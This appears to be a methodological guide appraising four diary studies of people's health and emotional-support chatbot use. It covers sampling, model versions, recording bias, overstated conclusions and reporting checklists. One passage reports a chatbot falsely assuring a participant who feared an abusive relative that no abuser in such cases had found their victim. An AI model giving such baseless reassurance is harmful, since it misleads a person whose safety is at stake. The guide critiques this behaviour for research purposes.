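Some researchers reject generative AI for interpretive work. *We reject the use of generative artificial intelligence for reflexive qualitative research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025), a position shared by 419 qualitative researchers from 32 countries, holds that reflexive analysis needs a person with a point of view to reflect on. In *Beyond Binary Positions*, Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026) argue in reply that complete rejection closes off new methods and misunderstands how researchers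 now work. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares many of the objectors' concerns but thinks they don't justify banning every use, and distinguishes AI-led from human-led analysis.

With 25 patients, most of the dispute can be avoided, because somebody has to read all 500 entries to write the histories and an LLM would save little. It is useful afterwards for checking the simple codes, such as whether a patient mentioned a pharmacist. It should preferably run on the team's own computer. *The use and methodological reporting of large language models in qualitative research*, a review of studies that used LLMs, notes this as one way to protect health data.

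### Findings that age before publication

The student logs that Ammari and colleagues analysed end in January 2024, two years before the paper appeared. One of its main findings is that students learned a lot about ChatGPT by rewording questions and adding context when it failed. How often they need to do this depends on how often the model fails, so students today may learn less this way, or learn different things. The link between use and the academic calendar has probably changed less.

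Over five years of interviews, the painters changed their opinions of AI pictures, and the tasks they gave to AI, several times. But they were still concerned about copyright and authorship in 2025, as they had been in 2022. In health studies, findings about a chatbot's answers will likewise probably become outdated quickly, while findings about shame, cost or an unfriendly receptionist will probably last longer.

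Donated logs shorten the delay between events and publication because the history already exists when the study starts. Cheng and colleagues, for example, included messages from August 2026 in a paper published the same year. In a diary study, researchers have to wait for events to happen, then transcribe, code and discuss the material. Their report should therefore give the dates of data collection in the abstract, name the model behind each quoted chat where known, and separate claims about the product from claims about people.

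Shortly before publication, the team can also put participants' questions to the current version of the chatbot, if the participants have consented and the questions don't identify anyone. If the answer to "what causes numb toes" now begins with the advice to get a blood test, the finding that the woman never scrolled down to that advice applies only to an older version. Her habit of ringing the surgery only when something gets worse does not depend on the version, although nobody can know whether a blunter answer would have changed it.

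## Appraising four studies of AI use in health

Most people will read far more diary studies than they run. Six questions cover most of what a reader needs to check:

1. Whose use is it? Age, illness and earlier experience with AI limit whom the findings apply to.
2. Did people choose the tool? Someone using a chatbot at a researcher's request can show what it is like to use, but not what would make a person turn to it.
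3. Which tool was it, and when? A scripted chatbot from 2022 and an LLM from 2026 have little in common.
4. What did participants record? The answer includes which sessions they had to write about and how the form worded its questions.
5. Who dropped out, and who could never have joined?
6. Does each claim match the evidence? A careful study can still have a sentence in its conclusion that its data can't support.

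The four studies below all followed people's health-related chatbot use for two to four weeks.

| | Cao and colleagues | Sackitey and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Volpato and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 25 patients in China | 18 people in the US, 18 in India | 26 students in New Zealand | 24 adults, 18 of them in the UK |
| Age | 19 to 56, average 25 | Not in the abstract | 17 to 35, average 23 | 18 to 44, half under 25 |
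| Tool | Own choice, mostly Doubao | Several, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI and Claude | Woebot and Wysa, assigned | Own choice, including ChatGPT and Claude |
| Length | Four weeks | 14 days | Two weeks per chatbot | Two weeks |
| Material | 587 entries, exit interviews | 277 entries | Weekly interviews, over 1,500 screenshots | 92 entries, 75 chat transcripts, 24 interviews |
| Enrolled | 42 | Not in the abstract | 34 | 32 |

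### What the studies found

Cao and colleagues sorted what LLMs did for patients into four roles. In the behavioural role, the LLM helped patients decide what to do. A woman with an inflamed ear asked two chatbots, both advised her to have a doctor look inside it, and she went to hospital. In the informational role, it helped patients talk to doctors, and 18 of the 25 said it had helped them describe their symptoms accurately. In the emotional role, it gave reassurance and company, which every patient mentioned. In the cognitive role, it explained things doctors hadn't, such as the steps of a throat examination. Patients also had complaints, and one said the chatbot couldn't remember what she had asked the day before and often contradicted its earlier advice.

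Sackitey and colleagues used an existing framework of people's goals when looking for health information, such as reassurance, hope, understanding a problem and planning what to do. Participants rated more than 70% of entries as completely or mostly successful on these goals, and satisfaction was 96% in the US and 97% in India. The 96% must be a share of entries, not people, because each country had 18 participants and 17 of 18 is 94%. Indian participants felt better after 94% of uses, while US participants felt better after 64% and the same after 34%.

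Xu and colleagues randomized which chatbot each student used first. Woebot started conversations, chose the topics and mostly offered preset replies. Wysa waited for users to begin and let them type freely. Eighteen of the 26 students described some bond with at least one chatbot. For seven of them it was only a "light bond". One of these students "kind of missed" Woebot after stopping.

The paper labels each student's bond with each chatbot but doesn't emphasise the comparison between the two. By these labels, 17 students had some bond with Woebot and nine with Wysa, although the paper's summary table adds up to 18 and 11. Nine students bonded only with Woebot and one only with Wysa. A split this uneven would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the two were equally easy to bond with. The interviews offer some reasons. Several students liked being led, especially when tired or with nothing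 particular to say, while others found Woebot's fixed replies frustrating.

Volpato and colleagues described how trust in AI for emotional support grew. Half of their 24 participants recalled being sceptical at first or feeling that AI was inevitable. Nine started with other uses and gradually moved to emotional ones, and 11 checked the AI's information against sources or what they already knew. Later, 17 learned to shape its responses, and 11 described a habit or a feeling of closeness. Trust remained partial, since 21 said they stayed in control and judged the answers for themselves. Thirteen worried about misleading or inappropriate answers, and 12 about flattery, addiction or isolation.

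### Whose use it was, and whose choice

The 25 patients in China had diagnoses ranging from migraine to breast cancer, but 24 were 30 or younger, and 23 had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. Cao and colleagues recruited only people who had used LLMs before, so those who had tried a chatbot and disliked it were unlikely to join. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have favoured LLMs from the start.

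Twenty-one of the 25 participants were women, and the paper's findings include no quotations from the four men. Five of the women had gynaecological conditions. One of them feared that doctors would think she had been reckless, and talking to Doubao encouraged her to get checked. Such embarrassment may partly explain why patients valued a private, gentle listener, and it may matter less to a 70-year-old man with heart disease. At least seven quotations come from one patient, who had the most clinic visits, 13.

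In the three studies that report ages, only one of 75 participants was over 44. *Are older adults using ChatGPT for medical advice?*, a survey of US adults aged 50 and over, notes that 80% to 90% of adults aged 35 and over have a chronic condition, and that researchers know little about how older people look for health information now that LLMs are widely available.

The Chinese patients could use any LLM, but the introductory session had pointed them to some. The paper lists those tools and the ones patients used in a single table. Six of the 11 tools are specialised health products, and nine patients used at least one of these. Some may have used these products before the study, but the paper doesn't list each patient's earlier tools. The study is therefore better evidence of what young patients do with LLMs after a short introduction than of how they find and choose them.

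The New Zealand students did not choose their chatbots, which makes the study less useful for understanding ordinary use but more useful for comparing two designs. Each student used both Woebot and Wysa, so differences between the two can't come from different people preferring each one. Most had never used a mental health app, so their bonds with the chatbots did not depend on years of habit. But students had to be interested in mental health chatbots to join, and 16 of the 26 studied computer science.

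The UK-based study accepted only regular users, so it excluded people who had tried AI for emotional support and stopped because they found it cold or wrong. The stages of trust therefore describe only people whose trust lasted. Volpato and colleagues state that their results don't extend beyond the population they recruited.

The abstract by Sackitey and colleagues doesn't mention how they recruited people, whether participants already used LLMs or how many dropped out. The preprint's page also lists no affiliations. One of the three authors has the same name as a user research lead in Google Research's staff profile *Laura Vardoulakis*. They are probably the same person, which would matter because Google makes Gemini, one of the tools that participants used.

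### Which tool, and when

Xu and colleagues give the clearest answer to this question. The students in their study used the public versions of Woebot and Wysa between September 2022 and May 2023, when both relied mainly on predefined conversation paths and on software that classified what users typed. Neither worked like ChatGPT, and some students were already comparing them with ChatGPT.

Some of the findings probably don't apply to LLMs. One student stopped feeling a bond with Wysa because it clearly misread what they typed, which an LLM would do much less often. Another complained that Woebot's preset replies felt like pressing buttons. Other findings depend less on the technology. Students felt closer to a chatbot that referred back to something they had told it, and the patient whose LLM forgot her questions was annoyed.

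The two other papers with full methods are vaguer about which model people used. Cao and colleagues name products but not model versions, and Volpato and colleagues used a form that recorded which AI people had chatted with but not which model. Findings about a chatbot's behaviour go out of date quickly, and without the model version readers can't tell which of the complaints newer versions have already fixed.

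### What participants recorded

The satisfaction rates of 96% and 97% look suspiciously high. Sackitey and colleagues don't state in their abstract which chats participants had to record. If participants could choose, they may have recorded satisfying chats more often, because useful answers are more pleasant to write about.

Suppose 90 of every 100 chats were satisfying, and participants recorded 60% of those but only 22.5% of the others, making them 2.7 times as likely to record a satisfying chat as an unsatisfying one. The diaries would then contain 54 satisfying chats and about two unsatisfying ones, a satisfaction rate of 96%. If the true rate were 80%, participants would have to be six times as likely to record a satisfying chat to produce the same result. Selective recording could therefore account for several percentage points of the reported satisfaction, but probably not for most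 of it. Pew's survey, which didn't use a diary, found approval about as high.

What satisfaction measures is a bigger problem. Reassurance and hope were among the goals that participants rated, and a wrong answer can provide both.

The gap between 94% and 64% in feeling better is probably too large for repeated entries from the same people to explain, but it could have several causes:

- Indian participants may have been more worried beforehand, or had fewer other places to ask.
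- They may have asked about different things. Someone checking a fitness plan has less reason to feel better afterwards than someone checking a lump.
- People in the two countries may use rating scales differently, with Indian participants readier to give a positive answer to a researcher.

The satisfaction rates don't test the last explanation. If Indian participants rated everything higher, their satisfaction should also have been higher, but the US figure was already 96%, which left almost no room for a difference. It would be better to ask both groups to rate the feelings of the same invented person, such as a woman who asks about a headache and receives a list of possible causes. If Indian participants rated her feelings more positively too, the researchers could adjust for that difference. Differences in how people worded their prompts are safer evidence, at least if the researchers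 classified the prompts themselves.

Question wording affected the other three studies as well. After each consultation with an LLM, Cao and colleagues asked "How did the LLM influence your emotional state today?" They report that more than half of the daily entries mentioned emotional support, and that it was among the functions patients mentioned most often. Asking about emotions each time probably prompted many of these mentions. The form also asked what role the LLM had played, so it is less surprising that the findings are presented as roles.

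Similarly, Xu and colleagues repeatedly asked students to describe their relationship with the chatbot, and Volpato and colleagues asked people after each chat which aspects of the responses had affected their trust. These questions suit the topics, but they make it hard to judge how much people would have thought about relationships or trust unprompted. In their final interviews, the New Zealand team also raised earlier themes with students who had not mentioned them. The paper's counts of how many students discussed each theme, including one discussed by all 26, therefore partly reflect the interviewers' prompts. The team warns that the counts do not show full agreement.

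Chat transcripts avoid some of these problems. In the 75 transcripts that Volpato and colleagues collected, the AI's messages averaged 266 words and the participants' averaged 38. In one chat, a participant feared that an abusive relative would track them down. The AI replied that it had seen many people in this situation and that none of their abusers had found them. It had no basis for this claim, and the participant's safety was at stake. A diary entry about how the chat felt might have recorded the reassurance and left out the unfounded claim.

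Cao and colleagues also had their patients' chats but did not analyse them word for word, which they list as a limitation. A doctor could have read 100 of the 558 entries that involved an LLM and reported how many contained the dangerous reassurance the paper warns about.

### Claims that go further than the evidence

Cao and colleagues conclude that LLMs are changing the balance of power between patients and doctors. They give good examples, such as a woman who put off a surgery booking that her doctor wanted to make that day so that she could discuss it with an LLM and her family. These show that some patients felt more able to question a doctor. The researchers didn't hear from clinicians or observe appointments, so the study can't show whether doctors listened more or decided anything differently. It also can't show that an LLM did more than a web search or a well-informed friend would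 have.

The paper also suggests that patients with lower AI literacy were more prone to over-trust the tools. Everyone scored between 4.8 and 6.6 out of 7 on the literacy scale, a range the authors call moderate to high. The paper doesn't break down over-trust by score, so the pattern is plausible but readers can't check it.

Sackitey and colleagues conclude that people are moving from browsing to "conversational prompting" when they look for health information. But all 277 entries were about LLM use, and the abstract mentions no record of web searches and no earlier period for comparison. The entries can therefore show how people prompt, but not whether they have stopped browsing. In the abstract, the researchers also attribute the differences between the two countries to culture. The two groups of 18 could also differ in age, income, first language and access to doctors, any of which might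 matter as much.

Xu and colleagues found bonds among seven of the 12 students with low well-being scores (58%) and 11 of the 14 with higher scores (79%). They conclude that the ability to bond doesn't strictly depend on mental health, which is true in the weak sense that some students in both groups formed bonds. But the study is too small to show that well-being makes no difference. The true share who bond could be anywhere from about 15 points higher in the low-scoring group to 55 points higher in the other.

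The study by Volpato and colleagues covers two weeks, but its account of how trust develops comes mostly from interviews in which people looked back over months or longer. Someone who now trusts an AI may remember their early doubts as a stage they passed through, even if they alternated between trust and doubt. The form asked for a trust rating on a five-point scale after every chat. The authors could have used these ratings and the transcripts to test their suggestion that personal, positive and persuasive language encourages trust, for example by comparing chats with more and less praise. The paper doesn't report the ratings, but the authors deposited their data, so other researchers may be able to run this test.

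### What the studies support together

Despite these faults, the studies agree on several points. The agreement is worth something because they cover different countries and very different chatbots.

People value a listener who won't judge them. A Chinese patient with a knee condition liked being able to ask anything without a doctor getting impatient. In the UK-based study, 17 of the 24 people felt safer from judgment or gossip than they did with other people, and privacy and trust formed one of the six themes in the New Zealand study. The pattern held for both scripted chatbots and LLMs.

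Many people also feel better after a chat, including 22 of the 24 in the UK-based study and most participants in both the US and India. They have similar complaints too, about generic replies, repetition and answers that ignore what they have already said. One Chinese patient compared the LLM to a serial flirt who uses the same lines on everyone, and a New Zealand student said that getting the same reply to "OK, I guess" every day made them feel a bit lonely.

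There is also some evidence that people don't simply do what an LLM tells them. Patients in China compared LLMs with one another and with their doctors, and regular users in the UK-based study said they judged answers for themselves. Both findings rely on self-reports, which may be biased because people like to see themselves as careful.

The studies have similar findings on how chatbot use feels to young people who were willing to try it and write or talk about it. They provide little evidence on whether the advice was right or whether anyone's health improved.

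The three results are not directly comparable. The first is the share of diary entries that reported feeling better (94%), while the others count people: 22 of 24 had a positive shift, and 18 of 26 students formed a bond. A few enthusiasts who write many entries can therefore raise the first figure much more than the others. The outcomes differ as well. *Consumer and Patient Health Information Seeking With Generative AI Tools*, a review, lists actual use, reliance, verification and trust as separate outcomes. A person can bond with a chatbot or follow its advice without doing both. The review covers only generative AI, so a study of scripted chatbots would probably fall outside it.

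Each study also did something that others could copy. Cao and colleagues recorded visits to clinicians as well as chats, which let them show how one affected the other, and published their full diary form. Sackitey and colleagues gave the counts behind several of their percentages, so readers can redo the tests. Xu and colleagues interviewed students every week, before later impressions could replace earlier ones. Volpato and colleagues combined diaries, interviews and transcripts, and noted where their own interview question had led people to talk about users in general rather than themselves.

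### Reporting checklists

Following a published checklist of what to report would have filled some of the gaps above, but it does not guarantee that a study is well designed.

| Checklist | Written for | Most useful here for |
|---|---|---|
| COREQ | Interviews and focus groups | Who did the interviews, how they knew the participants, and who refused or dropped out |
| SRQR | Qualitative research of any kind | The reasons for the chosen approach, and its limits |
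| CREMAS | Studies that prompt people for repeated reports during daily life | The prompting schedule, compliance, delays and missing data |
| CHART | Studies of generative AI chatbots that give health advice | How researchers tested and judged the chatbot's answers |

Xu and colleagues followed the 32-item COREQ checklist, so their paper describes the interviewer's background and states that the researchers did not know the participants beforehand. COREQ also has an item on saturation, which they report reaching after about 21 students. But they used reflexive thematic analysis, for which Braun and Clarke consider saturation unsuitable. Authors can avoid this conflict by marking the item "not applicable" and explaining why.

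CREMAS came from research on diet and physical activity in young people, so its items are written for studies in which a device sends prompts at set times. Researchers have to adapt the compliance items for a diary that people fill in after each chat, for example by reporting the number of days on which each person answered an evening question.

*Public-facing health information on achalasia generated by large language models* tested how well LLMs answer questions about a swallowing disorder. It followed CHART and had no human participants. A diary study would need CHART only if clinicians also judged the chats that patients submitted.

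Authors who follow these checklists should add what is specific to AI use. For an invented study, the extra details could fit into one paragraph:

"Thirty-three patients enrolled and 25 finished. All had used a chatbot for health before, and we suggested no tools. From 2 to 29 March 2026, they recorded every search for health information, with or without AI. They answered the evening question on 610 of 700 patient-days and reported no search on 280 of those. We name the model beside each quoted chat if the patient's screenshot showed it. We report percentages of entries with the number of people who wrote them."
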